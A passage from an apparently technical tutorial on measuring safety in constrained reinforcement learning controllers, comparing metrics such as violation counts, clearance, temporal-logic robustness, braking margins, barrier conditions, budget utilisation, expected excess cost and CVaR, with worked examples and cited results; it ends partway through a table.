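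A controller with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. On the same task, a third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, 0.19, because it had learned to take a short route straight through the forbidden region. Its final controller had an average cost of 9, well over the limit of 5. WCSAC had long streaks of violations during training, but its final controllers had an average cost of only 0.01, compared with 8.28 for CPO's. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

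Dividing by run length makes it easier to compare controllers whose runs differ in length. On a hopping robot task where runs can end early, TRPO-Lag had lower total costs than SAC-LB in the first third of training, partly because its runs were shorter. EMCC, which corrects for this, was 0.85 for TRPO-Lag and 0.76 for SAC-LB. But two seconds too close to a person count as 0.20 in a 10-second run and only 0.02 in a 100-second run, although the danger is the same. The longest streak in seconds is therefore also worth reporting.

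Batch size also affects EMCC, because the largest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value. In the circle tasks, CPO collected ten runs per batch and WCSAC collected one. This should have raised CPO's EMCC, so its lower result is more convincing than it looks. In other comparisons, the same effect could create a difference where none exists. If each run in the worked example were its own batch and the evaluator averaged all five, A's value would drop from 0.20 to 0.04, while B's would stay at 0.02. Evaluators should therefore use equal batch sizes when comparing controllers' EMCC.

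### The case for simple counts

Simple counts are easy to audit because anyone with the log and the definition of h can recompute them. They need no severity scale, and they carry over from one task to another. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same yes-or-no violation signal and the same constraint threshold for six tasks, so neither had to be tuned to a task. The tasks include an ant-like robot with a speed limit, a drone confined to an area and a car in traffic.

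A severity scale depends on someone's judgement. CARLA's scoring formula gives a collision with a pedestrian a weight of 1.0 and running a stop sign a weight of 0.25. Hitting one pedestrian therefore halves the score, and so does running four stop signs, though few people would call those two drives equally safe.

But a plain count also implies a severity scale, because it gives every violation the same weight. Under it, the drive with four run stop signs is four times as bad as the drive that hit a pedestrian. A better solution is to publish the counts as the part of the result others can check, and to add depth and duration in physical units, which also need no weights.

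### A separate count for each constraint

Counting each type of violation separately avoids the stop-sign problem. In reinforcement learning, the practice goes back to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019). Earlier work had added all violations into one number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues considered this total a good overall summary, but proposed keeping a count for each constraint alongside it. They recommended plotting all of these counts, both during training and in operation.

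Suppose a new version of a walking robot's controller reduces joint-speed violations from 1,000 to 900 but increases falls from 2 to 20. The total number of violations improves from 1,002 to 920, even though the robot now falls ten times as often.

The 2020 study of the cart and pole put the proposal into practice by counting violations separately for the cart's position, the cart's acceleration and the speed of the pole near its balance point, and plotting each count over a run. The plots show when the controller broke each constraint, so an engineer knows where to look for the cause. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) likewise reports violations per kilometre by type for four driving controllers.

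Violation counts for separate constraints can overlap. If a humanoid leans too far and drops too low during the same 30 steps, each constraint has 30 violations and the sum is 60, but the robot spent only 30 steps in a forbidden state. Dividing the sum by the total number of steps would overstate the step violation rate, and with enough constraints the result could exceed 100%. The evaluator should compute the overall rate from steps that break at least one constraint, and list the separate counts beneath it.

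## Measuring clearance to the boundary

Clearance is the distance from a state to the constraint boundary, positive on the allowed side and negative on the forbidden side. Unlike a count of violations, it measures how close the runs without violations came to the boundary and how far the other runs went past it.

### Minimum clearance, average clearance and violation depth

Minimum clearance is the smallest clearance in a run, and average clearance is the mean over all its time steps. Violation depth is the farthest the state went past the boundary. It equals the minimum clearance without the minus sign, or zero if the state never crossed the boundary.

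In the worked example, h is already a clearance in metres, so the summaries below follow directly from the minimum h of each run.

| Summary of the five runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the run minima | 0.196 m | −0.02 m |
| Median of the run minima | 0.28 m | −0.02 m |
| Worst run minimum | −0.20 m | −0.03 m |
| Mean violation depth, all runs | 0.04 m | 0.02 m |
| Mean violation depth, violating runs only | 0.20 m | 0.02 m |

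A has the better mean and median, while B does better on the worst run and both depths. A's mean of 0.196 m doesn't represent any of its runs, since four stayed at least 0.25 m from the boundary and one crossed it by 0.20 m. An evaluator should therefore list or plot the minimum clearance of each run, or at least report the worst one next to the mean. The worst minimum tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so the evaluator should test both controllers on the same number of runs.

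Controllers with similar violation rates can differ greatly in how far they exceed the limits. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to adjust the output of a simulated nuclear plant within temperature limits. They reported the mean distance of violation as well because a cost of 0 or 1 per step does not capture magnitude. A controller trained with a fixed penalty broke the limits 9.2% of the time, and one with a recurrent network broke them 8.0% of the time. The first controller's mean distance of violation was 0.2611, about 160 times the second's 0.0016.

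Average clearance is a poor measure of safety because long safe stretches hide a short violation. A robot that spends 9.9 seconds at a clearance of 2 m and 0.1 seconds at −0.2 m averages 1.98 m. The average is more useful as a measure of caution, because it shows how far a controller usually stays from the boundary.

### The same number in temporal logic

Engineers who verify control systems use the name "robustness" for the minimum of h over a run. The term comes from work on temporal logic. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "the temperature always stays below 80 degrees". Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), where a signal either satisfies a formula or does not. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas developed robustness as a numerical score for temporal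 logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). Alexandre Donzé and Maler defined such scores for signal temporal logic in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

The score follows from a few rules:

- The score of "h ≥ 0" at one moment is h.
- The score of "X and Y" is the smaller of the two scores.
- The score of "X or Y" is the larger of the two.
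- The score of "always X" is the smallest score of X over time.
- The score of "eventually X" is the largest score of X over time.

The robustness of "h is never negative" is therefore the minimum of h over the run. A positive score means the run met the requirement, and a negative score means it did not. Changing the values of h by less than the size of the score would not change this result. A's first run scores 0.30 m, so it met the requirement even if the values of h are off by up to 0.29 m.

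The same rules can score runs against looser requirements. Suppose a robot may cross the boundary as long as it returns within half a second. At each moment, the evaluator takes the largest h in the next half second, and the run's score is the smallest of these values. B's violations last 0.2 seconds each, so each of its runs passes unless it ends during a violation. A's fifth run fails because its violation lasts 2 seconds.

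Robustness depends only on the moment of lowest clearance in a run. A run that reaches −0.02 m briefly has the same score as a run that stays at −0.02 m for ten seconds, so the duration of violations needs a separate metric.

### When h is not a distance

Designers often choose an h that is easy to differentiate. For a round obstacle of radius R, a common choice is the squared distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre minus R². This h has the correct sign everywhere, but its size depends on the obstacle. At a point 0.1 m outside the obstacle,

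- h = 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07 m² if the radius is 0.3 m;
- h = 3.1² − 3² = 0.61 m² if the radius is 3 m.

The clearance is the same in both cases, but h is almost nine times as large for the bigger obstacle. This difference affects minimum h, violation depth and any tolerance in units of h, but not violation rates, which use only the sign of h.

For this h, the exact correction is to add R², take the square root and subtract R, which gives 0.1 m for both obstacles. If no exact formula exists, the evaluator can divide h by the length of its gradient, the rate at which h changes per metre in the steepest direction:

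clearance ≈ h / |∇h|.

Here the gradient has length 2r, where r is the distance to the centre. The estimates are 0.07/0.8 = 0.088 m for the small obstacle and 0.61/6.2 = 0.098 m for the large one. The approximation is accurate near the boundary and less so further away. At 1 m from the small obstacle, it gives only 0.62 m, and at the obstacle's centre it fails because the gradient is zero.

### Combining several constraints

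When a robot must satisfy several constraints, its overall score is the smallest of their h values. The sign of this minimum is always correct, but its size means little if the constraints have different units. Suppose a humanoid is 0.04 m above its minimum height and 0.4 radians inside its tilt limit. The minimum is 0.04, which makes height look like the tighter constraint. If an engineer measures height in centimetres, the values become 4 and 0.4, and tilt looks tighter although the robot has not moved.

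To avoid this, the evaluator can divide each h by a reference amount in the same units, such as the margin in normal operation. If the humanoid normally walks 0.08 m above the height limit and 0.5 radians inside the tilt limit, margins of 0.04 m and 0.4 radians scale to 0.5 and 0.8. Height is the tighter constraint, with half its normal margin left. Choosing the reference amounts takes judgement, so the report should state them and also give each constraint's minimum in its original units.

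For an obstacle with straight edges, the edge conditions are joined by "or" instead of "and", because a robot is outside a square if it is beyond at least one of the four edges. The exact h is the largest of the four edge values. The sharp corners of this maximum cause trouble for controllers that need derivatives, so Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, replace it with a smooth formula that never exceeds the true maximum. For a square with sides of 1 m, their settings would give about −0.04 m at a point 0.10 m outside the middle of an edge. Erring on the side of caution is acceptable in a controller, but an evaluator who used the same formula would record violations that never happened.

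### Why position alone misleads

A robot is 0.5 m from a wall and drives towards it at 2 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s each second. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m,

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The robot will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if it brakes fully from this moment. If h is the distance to the wall, the log shows a comfortable 0.5 m. Several other measures take the robot's motion into account.

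| Measure | Formula | Value for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | h | 0.5 m |
| Time to collision | h / v | 0.25 s |
| Braking margin | h − v²/(2a) | −0.5 m |
| High-order barrier | γh − v, with γ = 3 per second | −0.5 m/s |
| Reachability value | the best minimum h still achievable | −0.5 m |

**Time to collision** is the time until contact if nothing changes its speed or direction. An evaluator can compute it from positions alone, without knowing anything about the brakes. But the time a robot needs to avoid a collision by braking depends on its speed. With these brakes, it needs at least v/(2a), which is 0.5 seconds at 2 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 10 m/s. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict at low speeds or too lax at high ones. Time to collision is also infinite whenever the robot is not approaching anything, so averages are meaningless. The minimum over a run and the share of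 time below a threshold are better summaries.

**Braking margin** is the clearance that would remain if the robot braked fully now. If the brakes respond after a delay, the evaluator also subtracts the distance travelled during it. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds lowers a margin of −0.5 m to −0.7 m. The calculation depends on the deceleration, which can fall on a wet floor or with a heavy load. It also ignores steering, so a robot with a negative margin may still be able to turn away from a narrow pillar, although it could not avoid a long wall.

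**High-order barrier functions** build the robot's speed into the constraint. An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast h may fall. It requires

ḣ + γh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When the robot is close to the boundary, it must approach slowly. This works if the controller sets the robot's velocity, because the action then changes ḣ at once. Motors and brakes change acceleration, which affects ḣ only after some time. The designer therefore repeats the construction:

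1. Start with ψ₀ = h.
2. Define ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + γ₁ψ₀. For the robot facing the wall, this is γ₁h − v.
3. Define ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + γ₂ψ₁, which contains the acceleration.
4. Choose actions that keep ψ₂ at or above zero.

If ψ₀ and ψ₁ start at or above zero and the controller always satisfies step 4, both stay at or above zero. ψ₁ is a useful addition for an evaluator because it can turn negative well before h does. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses γ₁ = γ₂ = 3 for simulated robots. With that value, the robot has ψ₁ = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 m/s, so it is driving too fast for its distance from the wall.

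The warning is reliable only if γ suits the robot's brakes. At 1.5 m/s, ψ₁ would be zero and the robot would pass, but it would need 0.56 m to stop and has only 0.5 m. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because step 4 would require a deceleration of 4.5 m/s², more than twice what these brakes can deliver. With both multipliers at 2, the speed limit at this distance falls to 1 m/s, and the required deceleration is exactly 2 m/s². An evaluator should check the multipliers against the real brakes and use the same ones for every controller.

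**The reachability value** answers the underlying question directly. It is the largest minimum clearance that any controller could still achieve from the current state:

V(s) = max over controllers of (min over future times of h).

At least one controller can prevent a violation if and only if V is zero or positive. For a robot that can only drive straight at a wall, the best response is to brake fully, so V equals the braking margin. V is more general than the braking margin because it also covers steering, and it can cover disturbances by assuming the worst one at each moment.

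On a grid of states, a computer can find V by working backwards from the end of the run. At each step it takes the smaller of h now and the best V that any action can reach next:

V(s) ← min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

The computation needed to find V on a grid grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables, such as position and speed, need 10,000 cells, and six need a trillion. A neural network can approximate V for larger systems, but its errors carry over into the safety metric.

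The moment when V turns negative often matters more than the moment of the violation. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) uses the term "commitment" for the first action after which no safe continuation remains. If the robot holds its speed of 2 m/s, it passes this point 1 m from the wall, half a second before impact. An engineer looking for the cause of the crash should start there, since no later action could have prevented it.

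### Breaking a barrier condition without breaking the constraint

A barrier condition restricts the action and the constraint restricts the state, so a controller can violate either one without violating the other. If a robot has a clearance of 0.5 m and γ is 0.1 per second, the condition allows it to approach the boundary at up to 0.05 m/s. Approaching at 0.2 m/s violates the condition but not the constraint. With γ at 10 per second, the limit would be 5 m/s, and 0.2 m/s would satisfy the condition. A robot that is 0.10 m past the boundary and backing out at 0.05 m/s satisfies the condition with γ at 0.1 per second, even though it violates the constraint.

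Some published violation rates count actions that break a constraint. Zhao, Lee and colleagues report how often, and by how much, each controller's actions break the barrier conditions or the limits on the control input. In a task with three obstacles, an ordinary neural network broke them in 2.67% of cases and a constrained network called HardNet in 2.97%. The largest violation was 5.59 for the ordinary network and 1.13 for HardNet. These figures do not measure how many metres the system went into a forbidden region or what share of the time it spent there. Only the trajectory plots show that both networks also left the safe region when γ was fixed at 10.

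The same experiments show how strongly γ affects caution. With γ fixed at 0.1, all the controllers stopped short of the goal except one that could adjust the condition while running. With γ at 10, all of them could reach it. The paper's new controllers learn γ along with their actions, and they had no violations. But a controller that learns γ also sets how strict its own condition is, so its record on that condition can't be compared with that of a controller whose γ is fixed, though minimum h means the same thing for both.

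In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat clearance and the barrier condition separately when they score possible paths for an indoor robot. One part of the score counts the points on a path with too little clearance. Another penalises a path if h, measured from a fixed floor of 0.1 m, falls by more than 10% from one point to the next. A drop in h from 0.40 m to 0.30 m is therefore penalised even though both points are well above the floor. An evaluation report can also separate the two by listing the violation rate of h first and the violation rate of the barrier condition on its own line.

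### A flight test with three metrics

Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram drone along a figure of eight around two obstacles, with fans blowing air at 7.6 m/s across its path. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from each obstacle's centre, and h was the squared distance to the centre minus 1 m². They report the minimum h, the share of time h was negative, and the average distance to the obstacles, with each result averaged over five flights.

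| Controller | Minimum h (m²) | Time with h < 0 | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier, no wind | 0.07 | 0.00% | 0.13 |
| Robust barrier | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive barrier, wind model varies with position | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 |
| Adaptive barrier, constant wind model | −0.14 | 53.01% | 0.06 |
| Neural Barrier, learning starts after 500 samples | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 |
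| Neural Barrier, learning starts after 2,400 samples | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 |
| Neural Barrier, pre-trained, stage 1 | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 |
| Neural Barrier, pre-trained, stage 2 | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 |

The robust controller assumes worst-case wind. The adaptive controllers fit a simple formula to the wind, and the Neural Barriers use a neural network to learn the wind's behavior.

In the second row, the mean minimum h is positive even though h was below zero 0.06% of the time. At least one flight must have crossed the boundary, and the larger margins of the other flights pulled the mean above zero. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that this controller never violated the constraint.

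Depth and duration also rank the controllers differently. The Neural Barrier that started learning after 500 samples has the lowest minimum, −0.23, which corresponds to a depth of about 12 cm. The adaptive controller with a minimum of −0.11 went only about 6 cm past the boundary, but it spent more than half of its flight time there. The Neural Barrier's result suggests a rare large error, perhaps while the network still had little data, whereas the adaptive controller's result suggests that it settled past the boundary.

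Pan and colleagues write that safety was preserved throughout the experiment with the pre-trained controllers, but their table shows violations 0.41% and 1.38% of the time. The violations were small, about 1.5 and 2.5 cm deep, and the method guarantees safety only with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the flights. Even so, "close to the boundary on average" would be more accurate than "safe throughout".

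The paper also contains simulations with a required distance of 3 m instead of the 1 m used in the flights, so minimum h is not comparable between the two. A minimum of −0.42 in the simulations and one of −0.14 in the flights both mean a distance about 7 cm shorter than required.

Average distance can be misleading if it ignores which side of the boundary the robot is on. One adaptive controller in the simulations had a minimum h of −0.73, or 12 cm past the boundary, and was in violation 94.1% of the time. Its average distance after the first 20 seconds was 0.12 m. The average appears to count distance inside the obstacle as positive, so a robot 12 cm inside scores the same as one 12 cm outside. Pan and colleagues interpret a low average as good only when there is no collision. Keeping the minus sign for distances inside the obstacle would make the average easier to interpret.

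### How much clearance is enough

A large clearance can be a sign of failure. In one set of simulations, an adaptive controller never violated the constraint and was among the best in the paper when judged only on violation rate and minimum clearance. However, its estimate of the disturbance had not converged, and the robot had flown away, to an average distance of 4.9 billion metres from the obstacles.

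Ordinary caution can also make a robot follow its path less closely. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the robot's assigned path ran inside the obstacle, so the best it could do was stay just outside. Under a disturbance that changed over time, the robust controller kept an average distance of 1.59 m and the pre-trained Neural Barrier 0.16 m. Neither violated the constraint in ten trials, so the extra 1.43 m worsened path following with no visible gain in safety. Ten trials are too few to show whether the extra distance would have prevented a rare violation.

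The right margin also depends on the surroundings. Hu and colleagues argue that a large fixed margin makes a robot take detours and run out of time in open rooms, while a small one makes it take risky shortcuts in clutter. Their system, which predicts a margin for each point on a path, reached the goal in 78.3% of 300 simulated episodes, compared with 71.0% for a system with a fixed margin. Their system also scores smoothness and detours differently, so the adaptive margin may not explain the whole gain. Because the comparison reports only success and path efficiency, it does not show whether the successful runs kept more or less clearance.

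Clearance has to cover errors in the sensors, the timing of the log, the model of the brakes and the forces on the robot. Zheng and Mei subtract a term that grows with measurement error from their safety score, so that the controller keeps a wider margin where its sensors are poor. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference*, studied random disturbances by steering a simulated wheeled robot past an obstacle. As they increased the penalty for breaking the constraint, the planned path moved further from the obstacle, and the number of violations in 50 runs fell from 56 to 11 and then to 0. Since 56 is more than the number of runs, the violations must be moments or events rather than whole runs, which is a reason to state the unit.

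Saligrama's analysis of braking shows why a margin of zero is not enough even for a controller that has learned a great deal. A vehicle starts at a distance D from a wall, and the controller chooses its initial speed, the higher the better. The vehicle then brakes fully. Its true deceleration θ is unknown, but each earlier stop has provided a noisy measurement of it. The argument has four steps:

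1. The stopping distance is v²/(2θ), so the fastest safe speed is √(2Dθ).
2. After n stops, the controller averages its measurements and uses the estimate θ̂ in place of θ.
3. The vehicle then needs a distance of D × θ̂/θ to stop. It hits the wall exactly when θ̂ is greater than θ.
4. The measurement errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so the probability of this is one half for every n.

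More data makes the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. With D = 1 m, θ = 1 m/s² and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², the typical error in the stopping position is 3 cm after 100 stops and 3 mm after 10,000. The vehicle crosses the limit half the time in both cases. An evaluator needs to track both the violation rate and the depth, because the rate alone would show no improvement and the depth alone would suggest that the problem was almost solved.

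The remedy is to subtract a margin m from the estimate. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a violation in the next stop is

1 − Φ(√n × m/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probability of 1% requires m = 2.33σ/√n, which is 0.07 m/s² after 100 stops. The vehicle then stops about 7 cm short of the wall on average, and its initial speed is about 4% lower than the fastest safe speed. Doubling the margin to 14 cm would reduce the probability to about two in a million, if the normal distribution still holds for such rare errors. After 10,000 stops, 7 mm would be enough for 1%. The clearance a controller needs therefore depends on how uncertain it is, and it can shrink as the controller learns.

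This formula covers only a single stop, and the risk accumulates over many stops, so Saligrama also gives a larger margin that is valid for all stops at once. With this margin, the probability of any violation in T stops is at most 1/T², and the average loss of speed per stop still approaches zero as T grows.

The result also affects how to test a controller that has finished learning. If θ̂ no longer changes, every stop in this model ends in the same place, because the braking has no randomness. Without a margin, about half of the controllers trained this way would cross the limit in every run, and the rest never would. A thousand test runs of one controller would give a violation rate of 0% or 100%, so the evaluator would have to train several controllers to discover that the method produces an unsafe one about half the time.

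## Measuring use of a cost budget

A limit on total cost tolerates some unsafe steps, so an evaluator also needs to know how much of the allowance each run used. Budget utilisation is a run's total cost C divided by its budget d. When all runs have the same budget, the average over runs is

mean utilisation = mean run cost / d.

Suppose controllers A and B from the worked example incur a cost of 1 for each violating step and have a budget of 5 per run. Both have a mean cost of 4, so their mean utilisation is 80%. But B incurred a cost of 4 in every run, while A incurred no cost in four runs and 20 in the fifth, four times the budget.

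The ratio is undefined when d is zero and erratic when d is close to zero. In those cases the evaluator should report the cost itself.

### Normalised cost in offline benchmarks

In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. Papers on it usually report a "normalised cost". *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) reports the version from DSRL, a widely used benchmark. Normalised cost is the cost divided by the cost threshold, so it is the same measure as mean utilisation. A value above 1 counts as unsafe.

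Each result in their main table pools three different thresholds, which can hide a failure. Suppose the thresholds are 20, 40 and 80, and a controller has a cost of 30 whichever one is set. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which counts as safe, although the controller exceeded the tightest limit and did not adjust to any of them. Listing the result for each threshold would reveal both problems.

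The spread of the results matters as much as the average. On a task where a robot presses buttons, Brahmanage and Kumar's method has a normalised cost of 0.79 ± 2.10 and counts as safe. Costs cannot be negative, so a low average with such a wide spread means that some values were very high. If 2.10 is a standard deviation, at least one of the results behind this average was more than five times its budget.

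### Runs over budget on CarGoal1

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested several versions of their method on CarGoal1, the simulated driving task mentioned earlier, with a budget of 25 and 1,000 runs for each of five training seeds. For the versions in the table, training either limited the average cost or penalised only the cost above the budget. It also used either a single budget of 25 or many budgets between 0 and 30, which the controller received as an input. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

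| Training | Mean cost | Utilisation | Runs over budget | Mean overrun | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limited, many budgets | 24.4 | 98% | 36.4% | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Average limited, one budget | 21.1 | 84% | 32.6% | 28.6 | 9.3 |
| Excess penalised, many budgets | 11.0 | 44% | 9.4% | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Excess penalised, one budget | 2.9 | 12% | 0.7% | 8.3 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the runs within budget had an average cost of only about 12.0, which offset the expensive ones:

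mean cost = d + average overspend − average unused budget,

where both averages cover all runs and count zero for runs to which they do not apply. Here the runs overspent by 7.6 on average and left 8.2 unused, which gives 25 + 7.6 − 8.2 = 24.4. Such offsetting may be acceptable for gradual wear, but not for harm to people.

### Expected excess cost

The excess cost of a run is max(0, C − d), so a run that stays within its budget gets no credit for what it saved. The average excess splits into two factors:

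1. With probability P(C ≤ d), the run stays within budget and its excess is zero.
2. With probability P(C > d), the run goes over. Its average excess is then E[C − d | C > d], the mean overrun among runs that went over.
3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding them gives

E[max(0, C − d)] = P(C > d) × E[C − d | C > d].

With a budget of 5, controller A goes over by 15 in one run out of five, so its expected excess is 0.2 × 15 = 3. Controller B's expected excess is zero.

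Any two of the three quantities determine the third, and a report should give at least two. For example, in the first two rows for CarGoal1, the controller trained on one budget has a lower mean cost than the one trained on many, and it goes over budget less often. But its overruns are larger, and its expected excess is 9.3 compared with 7.6. A reader who saw only the mean cost and violation rate would therefore rank the two controllers in the opposite order from a reader who saw the expected excess.

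### Rare large overruns and frequent small ones

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) used this identity in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to explain why their metrics disagreed. Their controllers adapt to a new task from the record of their own recent runs, without changing the network's weights. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot (the four-legged Ant or the two-legged HalfCheetah) earns reward for running but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit it cannot observe.

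The comparison covers three methods. Safe AD imitates recorded histories of a teacher that first searches for the limit and then runs as fast as the budget allows. A-Lag penalizes actions with a high predicted cost and increases the penalty after each episode that goes over budget. CDT is an older method that also takes the budget as an input. Each test consisted of ten consecutive episodes with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 15.

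| Task | Method | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean overrun | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 12 | 2.23 |
| Ant | CDT | 43.24 | 36.4% | 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 3.70 | 12.3% | 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 3.59 | 15.8% | 13 | 1.99 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 22.06 | 23.9% | 85 | 20.2 |

On Ant, A-Lag goes over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the expected excess is nearly the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag goes over budget more often than Safe AD but by less, and its expected excess is lower. CDT goes over budget on Ant at almost the same rate as Safe AD, but by about 18 times as much.

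Two controllers with equal expected excess can cause different amounts of harm unless harm is proportional to the size of the overrun. If an overrun triggers a fixed penalty, such as an emergency stop, the controller with fewer overruns is better. If damage grows faster than the overrun, as when a motor overheats, many small overruns are better than a few large ones. The evaluator has to decide which of these cases applies.

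The penalty in A-Lag also had the side effect of raising the expected excess, which a violation rate alone would not show. With the penalty switched off, the same trained network went over budget in 21.0% of Ant episodes and had an expected excess of 1.56. Switching it on lowered the rate to 18.4% but raised the expected excess to 2.23, because the mean overrun grew from about 7 to 12.

Mean cost is even less informative here because the budgets vary, and the mean doesn't show whether the high-cost episodes had large budgets. Safe AD's mean cost on HalfCheetah is about half the mean budget of 7.5, but one episode in eight still exceeds its budget. The evaluator has to compare each episode's cost with that episode's budget and then average the excess.

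### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Two standard measures describe the upper tail of the cost distribution, which contains the runs with the highest costs. Each gives different information about these runs that the violation rate and the mean overrun together leave out.

A quantile is the cost that a chosen share of runs does not exceed. The 95% quantile is the smallest number x for which P(C ≤ x) is at least 0.95. To estimate it from 100 test runs, the evaluator sorts the costs from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. Requiring the 95% quantile to be at most the budget d is the same as requiring a run to stay within budget with probability at least 0.95. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write safety constraints as limits on a quantile in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

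Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. With 100 runs, the evaluator averages the five highest costs.

The four batches that illustrated the readings of a budget, each with 100 runs and a budget of 25, show how these measures differ.

| Costs of the 100 runs | Mean | 95% quantile | CVaR, worst 5% | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 runs at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 7.5 |
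| 4 runs at 0, 96 at 26 | 24.96 | 26 | 26 | 0.96 |
| 97 runs at 0, 3 at 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 600 | 29.25 |
| 100 runs at 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The third batch has a 95% quantile of zero because only three runs had nonzero cost. The quantile would still be zero if those costs had been a million each. CVaR does depend on the size of those costs, although its value of 600 is an average of three runs at 1,000 and two at 0.

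CVaR always covers the same share of runs, so it can be compared directly across controllers. The mean cost of the runs over budget may cover 36% of one controller's runs and 1% of another's.

The share of worst runs that CVaR averages over matters when disasters are very rare. On PointCircle2, a task that rewards a small robot for driving in circles, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report two controllers with mean costs of 4.5 and 5.0 against a budget of 25. Each went over budget in 0.2% of runs, or about 10 in 5,000. Those runs had an average cost of 26.3 for one controller and 300.1, twelve times the budget, for the other. The 95% quantile is within budget for both. For the controller with the 300.1 average, CVaR for the worst 5% is at most about 36, because all but 10 of the 250 runs in that 5% were within budget. Only a much smaller share, or a list of the worst runs, would make the difference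 between the controllers obvious.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

An evaluator with 1,000 runs may want to estimate the cost that only one run in 10,000 exceeds. The data contain no direct answer, but extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. It states that, for many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

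P(C > t + x | C > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how large the amounts above the threshold typically are. The shape ξ describes how quickly large ones become rare. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very large values remain plausible, and a negative ξ means that the cost has an upper limit. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold t and note the share of runs above it, p_t.
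2. Fit σ and ξ to the amounts by which those runs exceed t.
3. Estimate the cost that a small share p of runs exceeds as t + (σ/ξ) × [(p_t/p)^ξ − 1].

Suppose that 5% of runs cost more than 20, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. One run in 1,000 should then cost more than about 50, and one in 10,000 more than about 82. These estimates depend heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With ξ close to 0, the figure for one run in 1,000 falls to about 40, and with ξ = 0.4 it rises to about 67. A few dozen runs above the threshold are rarely enough to distinguish between these values of ξ, so the estimate needs an uncertainty range.

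Gao and colleagues fitted a generalised Pareto distribution and a normal distribution to costs from several simulated tasks, and found that the generalised Pareto matched the tail better. An earlier algorithm calculated CVaR from a normal distribution, which is risky because the normal curve falls off so quickly that it can make large costs look almost impossible.

Their aim was to train controllers, and an evaluator should be stricter about both the threshold and the sample size. They set the threshold at the mean cost, but the theory applies only when the threshold is high, and they acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme values do not stand out from ordinary ones. An evaluator should try several high thresholds and check that the answer stays roughly the same. Their training worked with as few as 10 or 20 samples, but estimates that are useful for training may not be accurate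 enough for a safety claim.

The fitted curve also doesn't account for the limits of the task. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step costs at most 1, the run can't cost more than 1,000, but the curve can predict a higher cost. Underestimating high costs is more dangerous. A robot that usually clips the edge of a hazard may occasionally get stuck inside it, and a curve fitted only to runs where it clipped the edge won't predict the higher cost of getting stuck. The runs with an average cost of 300 on PointCircle2 may be failures of this kind.

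### When a controller uses little of its budget

Low utilisation has at least three explanations. The controller may be cautious and give up some reward for safety. The constraint may be inactive, meaning the best way to do the task incurs little cost anyway. Or the controller may have failed to learn the task and be staying safe by doing almost nothing. In the offline comparison by Brahmanage and Kumar, CCAC had a normalised cost of 0.07 across nine driving tasks, but its normalised reward was −0.06.

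A budget sweep can distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator tests the controller at several budgets and records the cost and the return, which is the total reward of a run. This is easy if the controller takes the budget as an input, as those trained on many budgets do. The table gives returns from Moghimi and Ávila Pires, with mean costs in brackets. Returns are comparable only within a task.

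| Task and training | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
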